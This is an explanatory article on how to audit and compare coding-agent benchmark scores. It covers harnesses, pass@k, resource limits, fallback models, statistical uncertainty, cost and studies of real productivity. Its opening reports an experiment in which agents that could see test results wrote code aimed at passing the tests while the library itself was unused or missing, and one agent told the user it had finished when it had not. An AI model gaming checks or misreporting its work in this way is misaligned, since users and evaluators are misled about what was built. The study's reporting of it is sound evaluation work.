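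In six runs the agents had no access to the tests, and they delivered real libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them. In twelve other runs the agents could run the tests while they worked and see which ones failed, but not the tests' code. Eleven of these runs passed 221 or 222 tests. In seven of the eleven, the agent had put some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration, and the matching part of the library was unused or missing. In one GPT-5.5 run, the agent delivered a single file of 1,758 lines instead of a library and told the user that it had finished the job.

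Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the libraries. When they turned off the resizing feature in one GPT-5.5 library, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the tests had never used that feature. The same change to one of the Claude libraries made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

They don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were legitimate and the agents passed them. The experiment covered only two agents and one task, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it suggests why a higher score can come with a worse product. Agents that could see their test results also stopped doing some things the tests didn't cover. All three Claude runs without the tests included the agent's own unit tests, but none of the six runs with the tests did.

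### An audit checklist

Someone who only has a published score can do the first four checks. The rest require access to the tasks and the agents' work.

1. Search for audits of the exact benchmark version. Subtract the tasks that the auditors found impossible, and treat any score above the resulting ceiling as a question to investigate.
2. Compare the date when the tasks and solutions became public with the end of the model's training. If the company doesn't give a training date, assume that the model may have seen them.
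3. Find out whether the agent had internet access, who looked for copied answers, and whether flagged attempts scored zero.
4. Check whether the model's rank holds on a benchmark with newer or private tasks.
5. Run the tests on the untouched code, where at least one should fail, and on the gold patch, where all should pass. Song lists a task from SWE-bench Verified on which even the gold patch fails.
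6. For each task that every model fails, give two engineers the issue without the solution. Ask them what a correct fix must do, then see whether the tests demand anything more.
7. Pick 30 passing attempts at random and test each requirement in the instructions separately. If one pass in ten were bad, a sample of 30 would miss the problem only about 4 percent of the time ($0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$).
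8. Remove the project's later history and the reference solution from the agent's environment, and do the scoring somewhere the agent can't reach.
9. Repeat a few tasks in fresh sessions. Look closely at any identical patch that the model wrote without first reading the code.
10. Switch off the part that the agent had to build and run the tests again. If they still pass, they were checking something else.
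11. Report the score before and after corrections, with the number of tasks removed and attempts set to zero. Restore good work that a faulty test rejected as well as removing bad work that passed.

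## How to compare two models' scores

Two sound scores can still be hard to compare. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent at xhigh effort and Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent, according to Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. Before concluding that the newer model is better, a reader should check that both models had the same task version, harness, number of attempts, and limits on time and money, that their effort levels were comparable, and that the testers treated refusals the same way. Even then, the 3.6-point gap may be due to chance.

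### The version of the tasks

Opus 5.5's score fell 9.1 points, more than twice the lead in question, when Cognition moved FrontierCode from version 1.1 to 2.0. A benchmark's name is therefore of little use without the version number.

Combined scores go out of date even faster. Artificial Analysis published eight versions of its Coding Agent Index between May and November 2026. Version 1.4, which OpenAI quoted for GPT-6 Astra in September, and the current version 2.1 have only one benchmark in common, SWE Atlas, and the grading of that benchmark has changed. The 124 questions are the same, but Artificial Analysis reworded 127 of the 1,306 grading criteria and chose a different judge model, so its SWE Atlas scores shouldn't be compared directly with Scale's.

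Testers also leave out tasks that won't run on their machines. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. These omissions usually change scores little. Epoch AI calculates that leaving out its 16 tasks would change GPT-5 Mini's score on another leaderboard by 0.1 points, and could never change a score by more than 3.2 points.

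### The harness

GPT-5.5 had at least five different scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The first, third and fourth below come from R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026), and the other two come from Vaughan's (2026) copy of the public leaderboard of 9 June.

| Source of the score | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own figure | 88.0 |
| Public leaderboard, in OpenAI's Codex CLI | 83.4 |
| Anthropic's run, in mini-SWE-agent | about 83 |
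| Harbor's reproduction, in mini-SWE-agent | about 81 |
| Public leaderboard, in Terminus 2 | 78.2 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.9 on the same leaderboard in Anthropic's Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 4.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 when run in one harness and slightly lower when run in another. The two runs in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness, show that scores also vary by a couple of points when the harness stays the same.

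Weaker models' scores seem to depend more on the harness. BestHub's *How Harness Design Alters Coding Agent Scores* describes an experiment that ran two models in the same five harnesses. GLM 5.1 scored between 60.9 and 73.4 percent, and the smaller Qwen 3.6-flash between 38.6 and 66.0. Nine models that ran in a single one of those harnesses ranged from 48.6 to 78.0, so changing Qwen's harness could affect the score about as much as changing the model.

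One likely reason that scores differ between harnesses is how they handle a long history. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a harness using the same model and tasks. One version passed on the whole conversation, and the other shortened old tool results as the context window filled up and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. This made a large difference once the context window was running out of space. The most extreme case comes from ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning rather than coding. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard harness, where the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. It scored 99.9 percent in a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, at a lower effort level and for $19,000 instead of $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

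Other experiments found much smaller effects on success rates. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports gaps of 0 to 8 points between three open-source harnesses, each tested with two models. All but the largest gap could have been due to chance, but with only 50 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of five points. One harness used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. GitHub tested its own harness against OpenAI's and Anthropic's and also found similar completion rates but different token use.

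The obvious way to compare models fairly is to run them all in the same harness, as SWE-bench's maintainers did in February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8 percent, about four points below the figure Anthropic had published for it. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomes the shared prompt as fairer but notes that such a run doesn't measure the quality of each company's own harness. Researchers comparing the models themselves should use the shared harness, but a company choosing between Codex and Claude Code should test each model in the product it would buy.

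Even a shared harness doesn't affect all models equally. When Cursor blocked the internet and hid each project's later history, the score of Opus 4.8 at max effort changed by 9.1 points on one SWE-bench variant, while the older Opus 4.6's score changed by less than one point.

### Effort levels

More effort usually raises a score, but not always. Claude Opus 5 cost more at max effort than at xhigh but scored slightly lower on two benchmarks, one of them the Coding Agent Index. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* quotes an explanation from Cheng-Yuan Lee, who works on FrontierCode: at higher effort, Opus 5 tends to rewrite the code around a small fix, and FrontierCode's graders mark unrequested changes as errors. In one example, the model changed a single character at low effort and reorganised everything around it at xhigh. Lee's explanation is convincing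 for FrontierCode, but it can't fully explain the drop on the Coding Agent Index, which didn't include FrontierCode until October.

The labels "high" and "max" mean different things on different models, so comparing two models at "high" isn't much better than comparing one at "high" with the other at "max". Two comparisons do make sense. Comparing the models' best scores shows what each can do regardless of cost. Comparing their scores at the same cost per task is what most buyers need.

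### One attempt or several

Suppose a model makes three attempts at each of four tasks:

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass |
| B | pass | fail | pass |
| C | fail | fail | pass |
| D | fail | fail | fail |

Six of the twelve attempts pass, so pass@1 is 50 percent. Pass@3 counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts passes. A, B and C meet that standard, so pass@3 is 75 percent. A stricter measure, the share of tasks that pass every time, is 25 percent because only A qualifies. A launch chart could show any of these three figures for the same twelve attempts.

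If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. It would be wrong to put the average of 50 percent into this formula, which would give 87.5 percent instead of 75. Task D drags the true figure down, because no number of retries helps if the model can't do the task. With $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ passes, the usual estimate of pass@k for that task is

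$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ include at least one pass. Two passes in five attempts give a pass@3 of 90 percent.

OpenAI used the strict measure for GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, a test of spreadsheet work. IBTimes UK reports that the model answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. Its pass@1 must lie between 62.5 percent, if it failed the other questions every time, and 91 percent, if every question was equally hard for it ($0.91^5 \approx 0.625$). Comparing the 62.5 percent with a rival's pass@1 could therefore make Astra look much worse than it is.

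Pass@3 suits work where something, such as a complete set of tests, can pick out the successful attempt. For other work, pass@1 is closer to what a user gets.

### Time limits and machines

An attempt that runs out of time scores zero on the Coding Agent Index, however good the unfinished work was. When the Terminal-Bench team set its eight-hour limit, it noticed that Claude Sonnet 5 still ran into the time limit and the cap on output. Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The team had not switched on a setting that allows longer outputs, so some of Sonnet 5's failures may be due more to the cap than to its programming ability.

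Limits can also differ within a single leaderboard. Scale Labs raised the step limit on SWE Atlas only for newer models, so a newer model's lead over an older one may partly reflect the extra steps.

An agent's score also depends on the computer that runs its commands. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes a test of one Claude model in one harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with six settings for computing resources such as memory. In the strictest setting, the system shut down an agent's container as soon as it exceeded the amount recommended for the task. The score was 6 points higher in the loosest setting, which had no limit. That difference is larger than the gap between many neighbours on a leaderboard.

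Giving agents up to three times the recommended resources mostly prevented crashes. Crashes and similar faults fell from 5.8 to 2.1 percent of tasks, but the score hardly changed because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond three times, the score rose faster than the faults fell. Agents could install large software packages or run heavy tests, so they solved tasks that they couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, some models began by installing the standard Python tools for data science and ran out of memory before writing any code. Others wrote the mathematics themselves and needed far less memory, so which approach scores better depends on how much memory the machine has.

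The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points over 227 tasks, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, though it didn't measure this. It advises readers to doubt any lead below 3 points unless the testers have published and matched their setups. Anthropic competes on these leaderboards, but its advice applies equally to its own narrow leads, and Terminal-Bench's team used the same method to set the resources for version 4.0.

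### Refusals and fallback models

A model's safeguards may block benchmark tasks that involve security or biology. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers if the subject is cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers if it is biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Researchers call the substitute a *fallback* model.

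Suppose a model makes 100 attempts and its safeguards step in on ten. It passes 60 of the other 90, and the fallback model passes three of the ten. The tester can report any of three scores:

| Treatment of the ten attempts | Score |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 60.0 |
| Count the fallback model's work | 63.0 |
| Leave them out | 66.7 |

The middle figure is closest to what a customer gets. The last figure estimates what the flagship could do without its safeguards, but the estimate is valid only if the ten blocked tasks were about as hard as the rest.

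Artificial Analysis counts a fallback model's work like any other. If the provider blocks an attempt outright, Artificial Analysis retries up to ten times and then gives a zero. It also publishes how often each outcome occurred, so readers can work out the most that blocking could have lowered a score. If 2 percent of attempts were blocked, the blocks lowered the model's score by at most 2 points. Terminal-Bench's team dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because models kept refusing them.

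These effects can be large. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100 percent. Fallback might explain why Fable 5.2 trails the cheaper Opus 5.5 on that benchmark. If it still happens there, Fable 5.2's score partly reflects an older model's answers. But Fable 5.2 blocks about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did, so we can't assume this explanation is right without the new model's fallback rate.

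On Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, but Fable 5.2's leaves out the nine that a fallback model finished. Suppose Astra scored 60 percent and Fable 54.5, which matches the reported lead of 5.5 points. Astra then earned the equivalent of 73.2 full marks. If nine of those came from the nine missing tasks, it scored 64.2 out of 113 on the tasks both models did, or 56.8 percent, and its lead shrinks to 2.3 points. If it earned nothing on those nine, its lead grows to 10.3 points. Astra stays ahead either way in this example, but its lead could be anywhere between those two figures. Scoring Astra on the same 113 tasks would show the actual lead and would require no new runs.

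### What a combined index hides

The Coding Agent Index averages three benchmarks with equal weight and allows three attempts per task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Index points per task |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 0.25 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 66 | 0.51 |
| SWE Atlas, questions about code | 124 | 0.27 |

The benchmarks have equal weight but the tasks don't, so one Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as one FrontierCode task. A model that solves two more Terminal-Bench tasks and four fewer FrontierCode tasks has the same overall score as before, although a company that cares about mergeable code would see a clear decline.

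Every row of the index is a combination of model, harness and settings. The separate scores from Artificial Analysis are worth checking too, because an average can hide large differences between models on individual benchmarks. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 3.6 points on FrontierCode and 1.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but trails by 5.6 on ProgramBench. An index made of those three would put Fable at 67.4 and Opus at 67.7, which looks like a tie. If FrontierSWE, where Fable leads by 7.6, replaced ProgramBench, Fable would lead the index by about 4 points.

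### Could the lead be chance?

Even with identical setups, a score depends on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. The *standard error* is roughly how far the score would typically move if Cognition replaced its tasks with another set of the same kind. For a score $p$ on $n$ independent tasks, it is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.491 \times 0.509}{132}} \approx 0.044$$

or 4.4 points for Fable 5.2. The formula gives a maximum because it assumes that each task earns either everything or nothing, while partial marks and repeated attempts make the true figure somewhat smaller.

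Opus 5.5's score has a standard error of up to 4.3 points. If the two scores came from separate sets of tasks, the standard error of their difference would be $\sqrt{4.4^2 + 4.3^2}$, or about 6.1 points. The 95 percent interval for Fable's true lead, about two standard errors each way, would then run from −8 to +16 points. Two equally good models would show a gap of 3.6 points or more over half the time.

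This is too pessimistic, because both models did the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for everyone, and an unusually hard set lowers both scores together. Comparing the models task by task removes that shared luck. Here is an invented result for two models that each tried 132 tasks once:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 55 | 10 |
| **A fails** | 5 | 62 |

Model A solves 65 tasks and B solves 60, a lead of 3.8 points. The 117 tasks on which they agree don't help to separate them. All the evidence is in the other 15, which split ten to five. With $b$ tasks that only A solves and $c$ that only B solves, the standard error of the difference is

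$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{132}\sqrt{15-\frac{25}{132}} \approx 0.029$$

That is 2.9 points, less than half the earlier figure. It still isn't enough, since 15 tosses of a fair coin split at least as unevenly as ten to five about 30 percent of the time. Even if A had solved everything B solved plus five more tasks, the chance of a split that one-sided would be 6 percent. On a benchmark of this size, a five-task lead from single attempts can never be strong evidence by itself.

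The evidence for Fable's actual lead could be stronger or weaker than in this example, depending on how closely the two models' scores correlate across tasks. For a 3.6-point lead to clear the usual 95 percent threshold, the correlation would need to be about 0.9, which is high for two models that approach problems differently. The lead may well be real, and it is consistent with Fable's larger lead on FrontierSWE, but the FrontierCode scores alone don't establish it.

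Running each task more often removes only one kind of luck, the variation between runs, but that variation isn't small. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses. The same model's pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which is meant to make the model always choose its most probable next token. The researchers conclude that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

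But more attempts can't show how a model would do on other tasks. With $k$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks,

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\text{variance between tasks}}{n} + \frac{\text{variance between attempts}}{n \times k}$$

and raising $k$ shrinks only the second term. Suppose a model passes half the tasks 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. The variance between tasks is then 0.16, and the variance between attempts is 0.09.

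| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 | 1 | 132 | 4.4 |
| 132 | 3 | 396 | 3.8 |
| 132 | unlimited | unlimited | 3.5 |
| 396 | 1 | 396 | 2.5 |

For the same 396 runs, adding new tasks helps far more than repeating tasks. Repeats are more useful in a task-by-task comparison, because it removes the effect of difficulty shared by both models, and much of the remaining noise comes from variation between attempts. But repeats can't show whether A's advantage would hold on tasks that neither model has seen.

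### Cost per task

GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, both at max effort, score half a point apart on FrontierCode 2.0. That is less than one task out of 132, so the benchmark can't show which is better. The uncertainty is several points, so Astra could still be noticeably better despite the similar scores. The fivefold difference in cost is much too large to be noise.

Sol's prices per token are exactly a quarter of Astra's for input, stored input and output. If Sol cost a fifth as much per task, it must also have used about 20 percent fewer tokens. On Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index, Mynavi News reports a cost per task of $6.24 for the old GPT-6 Astra, $4.00 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $1.01 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's cost per task fell by 36 percent between generations, although OpenAI cut its prices for new input and output by only 20 percent. Fewer tokens and a bigger discount on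 stored input presumably account for the rest.

Effort levels can distort a cost comparison more than a score comparison. OpenAI claimed that Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at 5 percent of the cost, but the comparison was between Astra at xhigh effort and Fable at max effort. Fable at high effort would almost certainly have cost less and might have scored nearly as well.

Cognition defines cost as the average spent per attempt at list prices, including public discounts. Artificial Analysis adjusts for how often each provider can reuse stored input but leaves out the cost of supervision, which is important for a team whose engineers check every change. If Astra costs $5 per attempt and passes half the time, while Sol costs $1 and passes 49.5 percent of the time, each success costs $10 with Astra and about $2 with Sol. If reviewing each attempt, good or bad, also takes $30 of an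 engineer's time, a success costs $70 with Astra and about $63 with Sol, so the saving from using Sol falls from about 80 percent to about 10 percent. With review this expensive, a model that passed slightly more often would be worth several times the price per token.

### A model entry

A score needs about as much detail as the entry below for others to check and compare it. The models and figures are invented.

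| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Terminal-Bench 4.1, all 66 tasks | Same |
| Date and tester | 1–3 December 2026, an outside firm | Same |
| Harness | Terminus 2, version and prompt published | Same |
| Effort level | xhigh (best of the levels tried) | max (best of the levels tried) |
| Attempts | 3 per task, 198 in all | Same |
| Limits | 8 hours; memory guaranteed at the recommended amount, cut-off at three times that | Same |
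| Pass@1 | 65.2% (129 of 198) | 61.1% (121 of 198) |
| Pass@3 | 75.8% (50 of 66) | 74.2% (49 of 66) |
| Passed all three times | 54.5% (36 of 66) | 50.0% (33 of 66) |
| Safeguards stepped in | 4 attempts; a named fallback model finished them and passed 1 | 2 attempts blocked, scored zero |
| Set to zero for cheating | 2 attempts | None |
| Cost per attempt, list price | $3.10 | $2.40 |
| Cost per pass | $4.76 | $3.93 |

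The entry should then give the difference between the scores and its uncertainty. Here, A leads by 4.0 points in pass@1, with a standard error of 2.6 from the task-by-task comparison and a 95 percent interval from −1.1 to +9.1. The tester can accurately write that A scored higher and that B may be just as good. Publishing the result of each attempt alongside the entry would let a reader repeat the calculation, or check whether A still leads without the six attempts in which safeguards intervened.

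## Whether high scores carry over to real software work

Even a carefully matched comparison only shows how models did on the benchmark's tasks. A buyer also needs to know whether a project would accept the model's code and whether people would get more work done with the model. Researchers have studied both questions, mostly with older models, and AI companies have begun to publish their own records.

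### Would maintainers merge the code?

In March 2026, METR (2026) tested whether code that passes SWE-bench Verified is good enough to merge. Four active maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 *pull requests* (code changes submitted to a project for acceptance) written by five AI models. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them where each change came from.

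METR also gave the maintainers 47 gold patches, which these projects had merged in the past. They accepted only 68 percent of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code is bad. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted gets a score of 50. After this correction, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 points below the automatic ones on average, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

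Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or didn't fix the reported bug, even though they passed every hidden test. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the remaining objections.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the baseline is only 47 patches. The 95 percent interval for the baseline rate runs from roughly 55 to 81 percent, so the model with a raw rate of 34 percent could have an adjusted rate anywhere from 42 to 62 percent. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage because they couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments and try again, as human contributors usually can. But METR helped the agents by deleting leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers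 to ignore missing tests.

Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, is more than a year old, and it isn't clear whether the gap between maintainers' scores and automatic scores has grown or shrunk since. Across all five models, maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automatic scores. When METR included only the models that had been the best at release, the difference was much smaller and well within the noise. FrontierCode, which builds maintainers' objections into its grading, is a better guide to the current flagships.

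### Two tests on private company code

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 use companies' private code, and their top scores differ widely. The best agent on Real-SWE solved 38.8 percent of the tasks in September, while the best agent on SnowPR solved 62 of 65, or 95 percent, in October.

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from codebases that the firm licensed from real companies. In one task, invoices are going out without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. The agent's code must also report any address the service rejects, without blocking the invoice, and file each settled sale with the tax service. The agent gets all these requirements in one paragraph and has to work out which parts of the code to change.

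SnowPR comes from Snowflake, a data software company with a private codebase of 43 million lines. SnowPR's tasks are changes that Snowflake's engineers had already reviewed and merged. The average reference fix changes 262 lines in four files.

| | Real-SWE | SnowPR |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10, from several companies | 65, nearly all from one codebase |
| Attempts per task | 8 | 3 |
| Headline measure | pass@1 | pass@3 |
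| Best agent | Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | Claude Opus 5 in Snowflake's Cortex Code |
| Instructions | State the need; the agent finds the details | Name each new class or method the hidden tests use |

Part of the gap comes from the scoring rule. If Real-SWE had used pass@3, Fable 5.1's score would lie between 39 percent, if it always passed the same tasks, and 77 percent, if every task were equally hard for it ($1 - 0.6125^3 \approx 0.77$). Snowflake reports that 80 percent of single attempts passed on Java-only changes, which make up most of SnowPR. Counting single attempts on both benchmarks would therefore reduce the gap from 57 points to about 40.

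The choice of tasks probably explains much of the rest. In its largest search, Snowflake started with 13,965 changes from one month, and simple rules cut these to 4,218. A language model scored those for depth of reasoning and for whether tests could grade them fairly. AI agents then inspected 384 of the top candidates and passed 84, and people reviewed every task built from those. This procedure favours hard problems, but it throws out any change that needs more explanation than a task description can hold. Real-SWE's tax task looks like work this procedure would remove.

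The agents tested on SnowPR also had the guidance for coding agents that Snowflake's engineers keep in the codebase. Companies without such guidance should expect worse results. Even with that guidance, changes that spanned both Java and C++ passed only 55 percent of the time.

Both publishers stand to gain from their result. Specific Labs makes benchmarks, and a benchmark that the leading models fail gets more attention than one they have solved. Snowflake sells Cortex Code, and the record of 62 came from an internal mode of it that customers can't use yet. With the same model, Claude Code and Cursor had similar pass rates at higher cost, so the result reflects Opus 5 more than Snowflake's harness.

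Real-SWE is too small to rank models. Fable 5.1 passed 31 of its 80 runs and GPT-6 Astra passed 27, but those runs cover only ten tasks, and the standard error could be as high as 15 points. Real-SWE is still a useful warning to a company whose requests look like the tax task. SnowPR is the better guide for a team that writes careful specifications and has good tests.

### How METR measures time horizons

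A percentage score is little guide to how large a task a model can complete. METR therefore estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR pays professionals to do each task as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six runs at each task. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which in simplified form is

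$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50 percent horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. With a slope of 0.8, chosen here for illustration, its curve reads as follows:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
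|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 27% |

A headline could say this model can do 24-minute tasks or two-hour tasks, depending on the success rate used. A 50 percent rate is also an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

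The hours in a time horizon refer to how long a task takes humans, and agents usually finish much sooner. The eight days that Fable 5.2's subagents spent on an operating system therefore aren't a time horizon. METR's professionals start without knowing the code, like a new hire, so an employee who works on that code every day may need far less time.

### The latest estimates and why they are shaky

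OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the method. By February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take that figure literally and gives its 95 percent interval as 5.3 to 66 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

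The method needs tasks that the model fails, because if a model solves nearly all the longest ones, researchers can't estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that this makes it hard to tell whether the jump to 12 hours was real acceleration or a statistical artefact.

In January, METR expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, which mattered most in 2025. Those tasks' topics were public, so a company could have trained its model on similar work, perhaps without meaning to.

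A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A fairly small gain in ability looks like a large one when it moves a model through the 2-to-30-minute range.

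In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more broadly that the tasks are too artificial to show much about real jobs, because a program scores them, they involve no other people, and mistakes seldom have consequences. METR itself lists most of these differences. Artificial tasks can still show that one model is much better than another, but Witkin is right that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean the model could take over 12 hours of an employee's week.

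METR responded to some of these problems on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Designing a good test is closer to a senior engineer's work than fixing a well-described bug, so this result is relevant to how far coding scores carry over to real software work.

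### Do developers get more done?

METR's 2025 productivity trial involved 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed real tasks, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Davison recounts in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

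Random assignment makes METR's study good evidence about early 2025, when most of the developers used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. It is a poor guide to agents that can work alone for hours. The gap between what developers believed and what METR measured is probably more relevant to current tools than the rest of the study, and it is a reason to distrust any self-reported productivity figure.

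METR tried again with newer tools. In February 2026, it said that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that selection effects made its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes the statement.

A trial can miss a real benefit when developers choose which tasks to include. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours by hand. An agent would cut two of them to one hour each and make no difference to the other eight, reducing the total from 40 hours to 34. If the developer leaves those two out of the trial to avoid the risk of having to do them by hand, the measured benefit is zero. Developers who rely most on agents may also refuse to join a trial that forbids agents half the time. Those who do join can't easily say how long any one task took if they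 run three agents at once while answering email.

Company records let researchers study coding agents without recruiting volunteers. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard analysed work at more than 700 companies up to March 2026, as reported in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After companies introduced coding agents, lines of code rose by 30 percent and pull requests by 23 percent, but the rate at which teams closed tasks in their planning systems did not change by a statistically significant amount. Pull requests took 49 percent longer to merge, and the share that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled.

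Researchers at MIT and Wharton found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, agents that worked alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and software releases by 20 percent.

Both studies suggest that review is now the bottleneck. But a 20 percent rise in releases is a real gain, and companies may need time to reorganise their work around agents. Neither study assigned agents at random, so some of the changes could have other causes.

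### What the AI companies' own records show

Anthropic reported in a securities filing in October 2026 that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. This is stronger evidence than a quotation from a customer because it shows that Anthropic's engineers trust the model with most of their code, though it doesn't show that Claude did 90 percent of the engineering.

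Suppose an engineer spends three hours working out why customers can't log in, has an agent write the fix in five minutes, and spends an hour reviewing it. The agent's share of the code is 100 percent, even though the engineer did nearly all the work. That share can also rise without reducing anyone's work. If a team still writes 1,000 lines a week and agents add another 9,000, the agents' share is 90 percent and the team is as busy as before, or busier if it has to review the extra code.

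METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the strongest internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The two numbers measure different things, since progress also depends on computing power and on experiments that take time to run. Still, a twelvefold gain reported in an informal poll needs checking, given how wrong the developers in the 2025 trial were.

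METR judged that AI caused most of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI R&D by October 2026. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) comes closer to measuring real work, because it estimates how often agents finished the research tasks that staff gave them.

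| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The second figure is more relevant to someone buying a coding agent.

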